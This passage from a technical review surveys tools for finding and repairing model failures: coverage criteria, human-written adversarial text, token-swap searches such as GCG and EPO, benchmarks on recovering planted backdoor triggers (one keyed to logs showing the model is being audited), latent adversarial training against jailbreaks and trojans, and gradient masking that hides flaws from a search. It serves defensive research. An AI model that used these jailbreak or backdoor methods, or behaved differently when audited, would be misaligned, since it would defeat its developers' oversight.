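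*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five transformer-based language models. If coverage reveals errors, inputs that cause errors should increase it more than merely noisy inputs do, but the difference was only 0.32%. Most of the increase evidently came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide the generation of adversarial text increased the yield by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. The criteria were better at measuring a test suite's diversity, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another.

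One of the more advanced criteria, NLC, adds up how strongly the activations of neurons in each layer vary together. This sum has no upper limit, so no test suite can reach 100% of it, as a suite can with line coverage by running every line of a program. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion.

The number of neurons a test suite activates is a poor measure of how many faults it has found, and there is little evidence that this number helps identify which inputs are worth training on. Activating an idle neuron may still be useful if it leads to an unusual image that a person recognizes as a failure.

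### Helping people to write adversarial text

In the most careful test of repair, people wrote the inputs that exposed failures, with help from a gradient-based tool. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to filter a language model's story continuations and reject any in which a character is injured. Its developers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, treated any injury it let through as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

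The team trained the original classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts with continuations, then collected failures in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples without help. GPT-3 paraphrased successful ones to produce another 12,514, and contractors wrote 4,904 more with the tool. People labelled every example, so the labels did not depend on the classifier under attack.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, as measured by the size of the gradient with respect to each word's internal representation. When the contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered plausible replacements or insertions, sorted by how far they would lower the score. The contractor could thus approach a failure step by step, as gradient ascent does with an image, while making sure that the text still described an injury. The contractor therefore did two jobs that a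 prior and a labeller do for synthesized images.

Ziegler's group kept the training set the same size by removing a random ordinary example for each adversarial one it added, so any improvement came from the kind of example rather than the number of examples. The final classifier's 18,910 adversarial examples replaced about 11% of the original data.

The group then asked contractors to attack the classifiers again. The table shows the average number of minutes they needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

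| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| With all three kinds of adversarial example | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool, so the classifier's added resistance was not limited to the tool's suggestions. A contractor could still find a failure in less than half an hour. The tool saved a similar proportion of the time before and after adversarial training, but the experiment did not test the highlighting and the suggested words separately, so it is unclear how much the interpretability part contributed.

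The remaining failures seemed milder. The worst of ten examples against the original classifier mentioned a character's only remaining hand, while the worst of ten against the final one implied that a father had died. However, only one researcher judged the examples, without knowing which classifier each had targeted. Team members could still construct more blatant failures with the same tool by using different strategies from the contractors.

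Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. This suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were old and that the training had created few new ones. On 100,033 ordinary examples, the original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries. The original wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless text, and the final one 24.5%. The training therefore did not measurably harm or improve performance on ordinary stories, though the original classifier missed so few injuries that even a test of this size could hardly have shown an improvement.

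### How the gains compare with standard adversarial training

Standard adversarial training is a demanding comparison because researchers normally test the trained model with a new attack. In the 2026 study by Crawford and colleagues, the adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network typically scores close to zero. The 42-point average gain of Casper and colleagues is not directly comparable, because they measured it without a new attack and on a choice between only two classes.

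The protection lowers ordinary accuracy. In the 2020 RATIO experiments, adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.4 percentage points. DASH and Ziegler's method reduced ordinary accuracy much less, probably because their failures are inputs that people can label clearly and that make up a limited share of the training data. They also gave less protection, since both fine-tuned models still fail often on inputs chosen to fool them.

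The methods also differ in how much computation and human time they need. Adversarial training adds a search to every update, but the search is short and automatic, and the label comes from the original photograph. DASH needs a diffusion model, a detector and billions of indexed images, though it runs only once. Ziegler's study mainly required human time. At 13 minutes each, 4,904 examples would take over 1,000 hours, and more as the classifier improved.

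The studies also differ in how well they isolate the value of the failures themselves.

| Study | Comparison with ordinary extra data | New attack after training |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | None reported | None reported |
| Augustin and colleagues | None reported | None reported |
| *DeepXplore* | 100 randomly selected inputs | None reported |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Same total number of examples | Yes, by contractors |

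Only Ziegler's group made both comparisons, and the failures it trained on came from people using a gradient-based aid, not from activation maximization alone. The evidence that training on images synthesized by an interpretability tool repairs a model is therefore considerably weaker than the reported gains suggest. Testing with a new attack would also help show whether a weakness has been repaired or the same tool just no longer finds it.

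Neither approach can be relied on to stop attacks of a different kind. Adversarial training usually considers small changes to pixels, but pasting a traffic light over a bee is a large change. Casper and colleagues therefore expect training on a wider range of attacks to help. The 2022 replication on neuron coverage partly supports them, because adversarial training did not fix the failures that coverage-guided tools had found. Training on one kind of attack can help more against a related kind. In Ziegler's study, training on failures that people had written without the tool, together with GPT-3's paraphrases, already made tool-assisted attacks slower.

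## What changes when the model reads text?

The tool in Ziegler's study suggested words, and people wrote the text. A program can also search for the whole text, but the search methods used for images can't be applied to text without changes, and the results are often unreadable. Unreadable text is awkward to use as training data, so researchers have also tried having a language model write the examples, or perturbing the model's activations instead of the text.

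### Searching over tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-12B, an open model used in some of this work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A language model uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. All later steps work with continuous numbers, as an image classifier does.

Gradient ascent can raise an activation by changing the embeddings, but the resulting vectors usually fall between the entries in the embedding table and so correspond to no text. The nearest token can be far away, whereas rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 levels hardly changes an image. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes that rounding to the nearest token can leave only a low activation. Trying every text is also impossible, since there are about 10⁵⁶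 possible prompts of 12 tokens.

Token-swap search therefore uses the gradient only to decide which whole tokens to try. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers introduced in 2023 to make chat models comply with harmful requests. Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token a there with token b changes the activation by roughly

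(w_b − w_a) · g

where w_a and w_b are the two embeddings. Suppose, with invented embeddings of two numbers, that w_a = (0.5, 0.5), w_b = (1.5, 0) and g = (2, −1). The estimated change is then 1 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2.5. One backward pass gives g at every position, which is enough to estimate all 600,000 possible single-token changes to a 12-token prompt. The program samples some of the highest-ranked replacements, runs the model on each new prompt, keeps the one with the highest actual activation and repeats.

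The gradient gives only a rough estimate of how a token swap will change the activation, because a swap is a large jump and a gradient describes small steps. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested the estimate on swaps that GCG drew from its 1,024 top-ranked tokens. Swaps from the bottom of that list raised the activation nearly as often as swaps from the top, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. The estimate also tended to be too low for punctuation and formatting tokens. Chance had a large effect too. When the search started several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text.

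### Trading activation against fluency

Prompts optimized only for activation tend to be gibberish for the same reason that an unconstrained image search produces static: fluent text is a tiny part of the space of token sequences. Thompson and colleagues added a prior in the form of a penalty on improbable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximizes

f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the activation on prompt t. H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Lower values mean more predictable text.

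The best λ varies from feature to feature, so EPO searches with several values at once. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 8, and another has 6 and 4. With λ = 0.1 the scores are 7.2 and 5.6, and the gibberish wins. With λ = 1 they are 0 and 2, and the more fluent prompt wins. The method works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
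3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and change one token in each copy to a token from the list.
4. Score all the copies, and for each of eight values of λ keep the best one.
5. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search to escape local maxima.

A run takes about 200 seconds on one GPU and returns a range of prompts, from fluent text with modest activations to gibberish with high activations. In one test, the target was the output "dog", and the program rejected any prompt containing that word. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" made "dog" Pythia's most likely next word. Another prompt, which began "canine reading Bh triv", gave "dog" a much larger lead.

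Thompson's group studied one Pythia neuron by running the search 60 times. The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It also responded strongly to odd combinations such as "ie example, if", which would be almost impossible to find in a dataset. This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. However, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs. Many unrelated prompts also produced activations of up to 5, so the strongest prompts did not show everything the neuron responds to.

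When prompts had to be fluent, the EPO search had no clear advantage over scanning ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, using 50 random directions in Pythia's activation space at each of seven layers. EPO reached higher activations when any prompt was allowed. The scan did slightly better when they required a cross-entropy below 6, which is about two standard deviations above the average for short passages from the Pile. Borowski's group had similarly found that photographs from the dataset were more informative than synthesized images.

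### ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built 715 tasks to compare methods of this kind. In 205 of them, the method must activate a sparse autoencoder latent in one of two open models. In another 500, it must rewrite a given sentence in a short story so that the model predicts a different word later on. The remaining ten require it to recover the triggers of backdoors planted in models.

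The benchmark scores both the strength of the effect and fluency, and it counts only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Values below 3 often indicate repetition. On a subset of examples, people's fluency ratings correlated strongly with cross-entropy (0.94). The upper limit is generous, since Thompson's group treated 6 as the edge of ordinary text, though for a different model and very short prompts.

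Graham's group also developed two variants of EPO, because a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when only changing several words together would help. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist has GPT-4o rewrite the current prompts and adds the new versions to the pool. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a few random ones, and has another language model fill in the rest.

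The table shows how often each method activated the latents more strongly than the other methods did, counting only text in the permitted range. GPT-4o used a description of each latent and examples of text that activated it.

| Method | Beat standard EPO | Beat GPT-4o | Beat the strongest dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EPO | – | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
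| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 6.3% | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | – | 17.3% |

Prompts found by search raised activations clearly more than written prompts did, and the two new search variants improved on this modestly. The optimized prompts also corrected some misleading descriptions. One latent's published description misled GPT-4o, but the search showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1".

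GPT-4o did best on the story tasks, but it was given the target word. EPO sometimes met the objective in unintended ways. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the goal was to make the model describe the plan as "rash" instead of "sound". EPO inserted a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense.

The backdoor results matter most for red-teaming, and they were poor. Some of the models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. A search that changes one token at a time gets no signal until the whole phrase is present. If the trigger is "lovely blooming flower", adding "flower" alone changes nothing that the search could use to select it.

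EPO also failed to recover a broader trigger, which consisted of system logs indicating that someone was auditing the model. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect this trigger from examples. When EPO maximized the probe's direction instead of the wrong answers, its prompts caused the planted behaviour nearly 100% of the time. So EPO could find effective text once it had a suitable internal target. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

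### ADAPT and the case against fluency

ADAPT builds its starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, rather than from random tokens, keeping the prompts that activate the latent most. It then alternates between token swaps guided by the gradient and swaps guided by the model's predictions. It evolves three groups of prompts separately so that minor variations on one prompt don't replace all the others.

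Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 sparse autoencoder latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their activation ratio divides the optimized prompt's activation by the highest activation among the dataset examples, so a ratio above 1 means the prompt activated the latent more strongly than any of those examples did. Their activation rank is the prompt's place among the top 15 examples. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of latents, EPO on 78.6%, and a gradient-free beam search on 84.0%.

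In the comparison by Cardoso's group, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. The scoring probably explains much of the reversal, because ContextBench excludes text outside its fluency range and Cardoso's group counted raw activation. EPO also searches across prompts that range from fluent to unreadable, while the version of GCG that the group used optimized six prompts independently.

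Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency matters for understanding a latent. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations its prompts produced, and larger penalties lowered them further. Three raters, one of them an author, judged on a five-point scale how clearly prompts for 60 latents showed the right pattern. The penalty hardly changed GCG's ratings, and ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's with or without it. For GCG without a penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645), so a jumble of tokens can still show what a latent detects. But the raters could see an explanation and dataset examples, which made the pattern easier to spot than it would be for an unknown latent.

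The method can also target two latents at once. Given one latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. This could help find errors that depend on a combination of features, as with the bee and the traffic light.

The case for fluency is stronger when the aim is to find or repair failures. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in deployment and harder to detect. Jumbled prompts may help a person understand what a latent detects, but training on them may only teach a model to recognize jumbled prompts.

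### Glitch tokens

A strange input can still expose a real failure in text. In early 2023, for example, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were developing a form of feature visualization for language models, which searches for prompts that make a chosen output as likely as possible. While developing it, they grouped the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models by embedding and noticed some odd tokens, including the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp".

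When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat that name, it answered "distribute". Other tokens of this kind led to evasions, insults or unrelated words. The models were already in public use and anyone could type these strings, so the failure could happen in practice, though ordinary users would rarely have encountered it.

The likely cause is a mismatch between two datasets. The text used to build the vocabulary contained these names often enough for each to become a single token, but the text used to train the models hardly contained them, so their embeddings stayed close to their random starting values. This suggests changing the vocabulary rather than training on optimized prompts. OpenAI's later models use a different vocabulary, in which the username is no longer a single token. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the faulty tokens while studying the space they were searching, not in the search's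 output.

### Fine-tuning on optimized text

Thompson's, Graham's and Cardoso's groups used their prompts to study models, not to train them, so their results do not show whether a prompt that maximizes an internal latent makes a good training example.

Researchers have more experience with prompts optimized for a harmful output. R2D2, a defence published in 2024 with the HarmBench safety test, fine-tunes a chat model to refuse harmful requests while GCG keeps updating the attack prompts. This is adversarial training with token swaps in place of pixel changes. As with images, the original label still applies, because the model should still refuse a request for help with a crime when a string of gibberish follows it.

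A prompt that only activates an "example" neuron has no such label. Language models normally learn by predicting the next token, so ordinary training on gibberish prompts would teach a model to produce gibberish. A developer could instead pair each prompt with a chosen reply, such as a request for clarification. This resembles giving fooling images their own class, and when Nguyen's digit classifiers were trained that way, new searches still found images that fooled them.

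### Having a model write the examples

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use an interpretability tool to decide what the training data should contain and leave the writing to a language model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method then has five steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads the ten text passages that activate each latent most, describes what they have in common and judges whether this is relevant to the task.
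2. The program lists the relevant latents that are active somewhere in a reference dataset but nowhere in the starting dataset. These are the missing latents.
3. For each missing latent, a language model writes several candidates from the description. The program picks one that activates the latent strongly and one that activates it weakly.
4. The language model sees this pair as a demonstration and writes new examples.
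5. The program keeps the examples that activate the latent above a threshold.

Li and colleagues measure success by feature activation coverage, the share of the relevant latents that the new data activate. In the toxicity task below, the method covered 81.8% of them, compared with 69.6% when the language model worked from the description alone.

They fine-tuned models on small final datasets for four tasks: detecting toxic requests (200 examples); reward modelling, which predicts the answers people prefer (300); steering a model towards or away from two behaviours (three); and following instructions (2,000). They also trained models in the same way on the same number of examples from each of seven other methods of generating data with language models.

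| Task and measure | Baseline | Best of the seven other methods | Data for missing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, area under the precision-recall curve | 39.0% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Reward modelling, accuracy | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Steering sycophancy, change in accuracy | 16.7 points | 21.3 points | 40.7 points |
| Steering survival instinct, change in accuracy | −2.0 points | 23.3 points | 40.0 points |
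| Instructions, length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8% | 11.3% | 20.3% |

The comparison with other synthetic data is more informative than the gain over the baseline. For toxicity and reward modelling, Li's group reports the same baseline scores whether it trains only the final layer or adapts the whole network, so part of the gain in the table may come from adapting more of the network. With only the final layer trained, the method scored 49.1% on toxicity, compared with 45.4% for the best alternative. The steering results are weak evidence because they rest on three examples and the scores of several other methods varied by 20 points or more between runs.

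The choice of latents made a clear difference. The toxicity score was 50.6% when the program picked latents at random, and 45.6% when it grouped the model's raw activations into clusters and wrote examples for the sparsely covered clusters. Covering more of the missing latents also helped when the number of examples stayed at 200. Gains were much smaller on harder reasoning, at most 1.5 percentage points on school mathematics and on programming. Li and colleagues suspect that such skills depend on several layers, while their autoencoder uses activations from only one.

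In image models, by contrast, neuron coverage was a poor guide to useful tests. One difference is that Li's group counts only latents judged relevant to the task, and two human annotators agreed with about 85% of those judgments. Another is that the language model writes ordinary text, so meaningless patterns can't raise coverage as easily as they can in an unconstrained search.

Latents can also show what a model still lacks. After one round of training, Li and colleagues found 113 latents still missing and generated examples for them, which raised the toxicity score from 61.1% to 64.2%. Latents found in Llama helped train two models from other developers, so the missing features were not unique to one model.

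### Written text compared with optimized text

ContextBench showed that text written by GPT-4o almost never activates a latent as strongly as optimized text. The examples from Li's group also produced fairly weak activations. When the group required an activation above 2 instead of above 0, coverage in the toxicity task fell from 81.8% to 40.7%.

Strong activation seems to matter little for training. A version of the method that accounted for activation strength scored 63.0% on toxicity, while one that only checked whether the latent was active scored 62.6%. A training example apparently needs to contain the feature, but not in its most extreme form. Written text is also easier to label. A request for advice on robbing a house is recognizably toxic, whereas a string of tokens that activates the same latent may not be a request.

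The drawback is that a language model can write only about what someone has described. If the description is wrong, the examples will be wrong, though checking their activations catches some mistakes. When Li and colleagues gave 20% of the latents the description of another latent, the toxicity score fell from 62.6% to 58.9%. A fault that nobody has described, such as a response to "exmaple" or to a forgotten username, would probably never appear in the data. Optimized prompts are better suited to finding such faults. A developer could then describe what the prompts have in common and ask a language model to write natural examples, much as DASH used synthesized pictures to find real photographs.

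### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the search over text altogether. The adversary changes the model's internal activations, which are continuous, so ordinary gradient ascent works. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into an early part f and a later part g and solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

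Ordinary adversarial training would use f(xᵢ + δᵢ) instead. The method still needs clean examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, but it doesn't need an input that triggers the failure.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a trojan trigger raises the activation along one internal direction from 0 to 1, and that the rest of the model then adds 5 to the score of a wrong output. Clean text leaves the activation at 0, so ordinary fine-tuning never exposes the fault. An adversary that is allowed to change activations by 1 can produce the same increase directly. This raises the loss, and training then weakens the link between the direction and the wrong output, even though nobody has found the trigger.

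Many perturbed activations correspond to no possible input, so some of the training may be wasted on artifacts. Casper and colleagues limited this by keeping each activation within the range produced by the current batch of data. The method also produces nothing a person can read, so a developer may end up with a safer model without learning what was wrong with it.

The team planted trojans in several models and then fine-tuned them on clean data with latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations of the activations. They also tested an ImageNet classifier against 18 kinds of attack that none of the training had used. They compared the methods by the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness that each achieved. By this measure, latent adversarial training improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for both the unseen attacks and patch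 trojans, but by only 1.5% for natural-feature trojans, which are probably the most realistic kind.

The gains on text were also small. The team trained a classifier on data from Ziegler's study to detect injuries in stories, planted eight trojans in it, and tested it on human-written adversarial text. Latent adversarial training was about 1% better than adversarial training on the embeddings, against both the trojans and the human-written attacks.

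For Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that generates text, latent adversarial training removed trojans better when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, while adversarial training on the embeddings removed the same trojans better with another. With some settings and stopping times, all three methods strengthened the trojans, and a developer who did not know the triggers could not have noticed. Casper and colleagues also found latent adversarial training less predictable than adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer.

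### Targeted versions and later work

Those perturbations were chosen only to raise the loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) gives the adversary a specific goal, such as making the model comply with a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The paper reports that this protects against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) better than R2D2 does, with orders of magnitude less computation. Much of that saving is plausible, since a few gradient steps on activations replace a long search over tokens. The method also helped remove backdoors when the trigger was unknown.

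Later studies examine why this works and how to do it with less computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares how models represent harmful and harmless instructions, and concludes that the training reorganizes the internal representation of refusal instead of only adjusting surface responses. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) replaces the adversary with random perturbations of vulnerable layers. The method needs only 20 training steps, after which the developer blends the new weights with the original ones to protect general ability. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) saves computation by updating fewer parameters and computing attacks on a pruned copy of the model.

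*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) applies a search like Neural Cleanse's to activations instead of pixels, then fine-tunes the model using the change it finds for the suspect class. It assumes that only one class is affected.

One successor uses no harmful content. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) trains models on 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". An adversary perturbs the model's activations to make it agree with each statement, and training teaches the model to answer "I do not agree with this statement" anyway. The procedure takes minutes on one GPU and uses 75 times fewer examples than the standard targeted method.

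On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the success rate of harmful requests fell to nearly zero, both for direct requests and for five kinds of jailbreak. Two of the jailbreak methods, including GCG, searched for new prompts against the trained model, a kind of test that most of the image studies lacked. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same but began to fall if training continued past 30 steps. On Llama-3-8B, the standard method resisted some of the attacks slightly better.

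Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a model represents agreeable personality traits and the avoidance of harm in overlapping ways. A simpler explanation is that training on 66 copies of the same disagreeing answer makes the model more likely to refuse. Their check partly supports this, since the model refused 66% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 53% before training. But with the standard method, it refused 99% of them at a similar level of protection, so a general tendency to refuse probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

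## Does training on a tool's outputs teach the model to evade the tool?

After training a model on the failures that a tool found, a developer will probably run the tool again. If the tool finds nothing, the training may have repaired the model, or it may have changed the model in a way that stops the tool from working. Most of the repair studies on images did not report a new search after training, so both remain possible. Research on adversarial examples, trojans and probes gives some idea of when each is likely.

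### Inputs and scores

A developer can label the images or texts that a tool produces and add them to the training data. The loss then depends on the model's answers, not on anything the tool measures. A developer can also put the tool's score into the loss or reward, for example by penalizing a language model whenever a toxicity probe gives a high reading. The model can reduce that penalty by becoming less toxic, or by changing the activations the probe reads while remaining toxic.

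Evidence about adversarial examples and trojans concerns training on inputs, while evidence about probes mostly concerns training on scores. Some methods, such as JEM and the worst-case-noise training of Hein and colleagues, do both. They search for inputs that maximize a quantity, then train the model to lower that same quantity.

### What an empty search can mean

Suppose a classifier labels bees as flies when the picture contains a traffic light. A developer trains it on generated patches with the correct labels, and a new search finds no patch that causes the error. The training may have repaired the flaw, so that neither traffic lights nor anything else causes the error. It may have displaced the flaw, so that traffic lights are harmless but some object that the generator rarely draws now has the same effect. Or it may have concealed the flaw, so that a traffic light still causes the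 error but the search fails to find it.

| What happened | Traffic light pasted into new photographs | Same search again | Different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Correct answer | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Displacement | Correct answer | Finds nothing | May find a new error |
| Concealment | Wrong answer | Finds nothing | May find the old error |

Rerunning the same search gives the same result in all three cases. For example, scaled-up noise could still fool the house-number classifier from Hein's group after the search had almost stopped finding anything. The retrained digit classifiers from Nguyen and colleagues were at least easy to diagnose, because the original search kept finding fooling images.

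### Gradient masking

Training can accidentally hide a flaw from the tool, even if the training data contains nothing about it. Searches such as activation maximization follow the gradient, so they fail if training makes the gradient misleading near the starting point. Researchers call this gradient masking.

For example, suppose that moving a photograph a distance t in some direction changes the score of a wrong class by 5t. Training then reverses this slope within 0.05 of the photograph and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The gradient at the photograph now points the wrong way, so a search that takes one step of length 1 along it lowers the score by 4.5. Moving the photograph by 1 in the original direction still raises the score by 4.5, compared with 5 before training. A search that first jumped 0.1 in either direction along this line would find the original slope.

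Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found much the same thing in real networks. They studied an Inception v3 classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack that changes each pixel by up to 16 of 256 levels. The table shows how often that network and an ordinary one misclassified images under several attacks of the same size.

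| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step, as in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step computed on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The training seemed to cut the error rate by 43 percentage points, but the improvement fell to 15 points when a small random step was added to the start of the attack, so only part of the apparent protection was real. Against the trained network, a random first step worked better than a gradient step. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so they had not vanished, but they now poorly predicted the loss a little further away.

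The training also made the attack less effective. Images computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% in Inception v4, while images computed on the adversarially trained version caused 31.1%. Inception v4 had received no adversarial training, so learned resistance cannot explain the difference.

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. If A(θ, x) is the image that the attack makes from photograph x using the current weights θ, then

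L(θ, A(θ, x), y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Training lowers the loss on the images the attack finds, but security depends on the highest loss on any nearby image. The loss on the images the attack finds can fall because no nearby image has a high loss any more, or because the attack no longer finds the ones that do.

To fix this, they computed some of the attack images on other networks with frozen weights, whose gradients the training cannot affect. The highest error rate under attacks computed on networks not used in training then fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The retrained network was still about as vulnerable as before to the random-step attack on its own gradients, so the fix reduced the masking without making the network secure. A developer could do the same with activation maximization by synthesizing some of the inputs on frozen copies of the model.

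*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference relied on gradient masking. Researchers later used a list of five warning signs to rule out masking, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass the checklist and still depend on masked gradients.

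### Masking in current research

Researchers continue to use single-step attacks because adversarial training with them takes much less computation, but masking can still appear partway through training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack. In a single pass through the data, the network's accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. It remained robust to the training attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose.

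Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. The average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimizing the loss does little to undo the damage. Testing with a weaker, three-step attack didn't reveal the collapse, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the network.

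The remedy is to run the ten-step attack on held-out validation images after each pass through the training data, and to reset the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. Pan applied this to an improved single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, and none of the runs with the check collapsed. Resetting did not work for the plain single-step method, because the running average eventually drifted too.

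Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a trojan. In their account, the perturbations from the training attack contain patterns that differ by class, and the network learns to treat these patterns like a planted trigger. It can then classify the attacked images correctly without becoming robust to anything else. Smith and colleagues found a similar shortcut, in which a network distinguished old classes from new ones by the traces of synthesis.

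None of these experiments trained on activation-maximizing inputs, but masking requires only a gradient search whose results feed back into training. It may have occurred in a closely related method. When Augustin's group trained a ResNet-50 to be unconfident near unfamiliar photographs, the search seemed to stop working partway through training. Longer searches and random starting points make masking less likely but require more computation.

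### Clearer visualizations after adversarial training

Adversarial training can also make activation maximization work better. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s by maximizing single units in the last layer before the class scores, using plain gradient steps and no prior. For the ordinary network, the resulting images often looked meaningless or hardly differed from the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, they contained recognizable features, such as insect legs or a long fish, and each unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting points.

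The test photographs that most strongly activated those units showed the same features. Without this match, a clear picture could be an artifact of the search.

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the result to a prior that training builds into the network. An adversarially trained network relies less on fine patterns that people overlook, so a search must produce something visible to raise a unit's activation. In another experiment, they tried to change one image until its activations matched those of an unrelated image. An almost invisible change was enough for the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network required changes far larger than any used in its training. This suggests that the training had altered more than the network's response to one attack.

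So training on the results of a gradient search doesn't necessarily ruin later gradient searches. However, the evidence comes mostly from looking at example pictures, and the training inputs were slightly altered photographs, not images synthesized from noise. Clear visualizations also don't show that a network is free of faults. In Denain and Steinhardt's study, pictures from networks that could not recognize one class at all looked normal.

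In *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023) changed the training data to improve visualizations. They removed the backgrounds from photographs and did not train on any visualizations, so their study doesn't test whether training on a tool's outputs teaches a model to evade the tool. They trained four ResNet-18s on a dataset with 20 classes and judged the visualizations by eye. The network trained on objects against black backgrounds gave much clearer visualizations than the one trained on normal photographs, including cats with recognizable ears and eyes.

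Its accuracy on normal validation photographs was 83.55%, compared with 94.81% for the ordinary network. With random noise as the background, accuracy was 78.95%. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about evasion. It does show that a network can produce better visualizations than another and still be less accurate, so better visualizations don't prove that a network has been repaired.

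### Trojans that survive safety training

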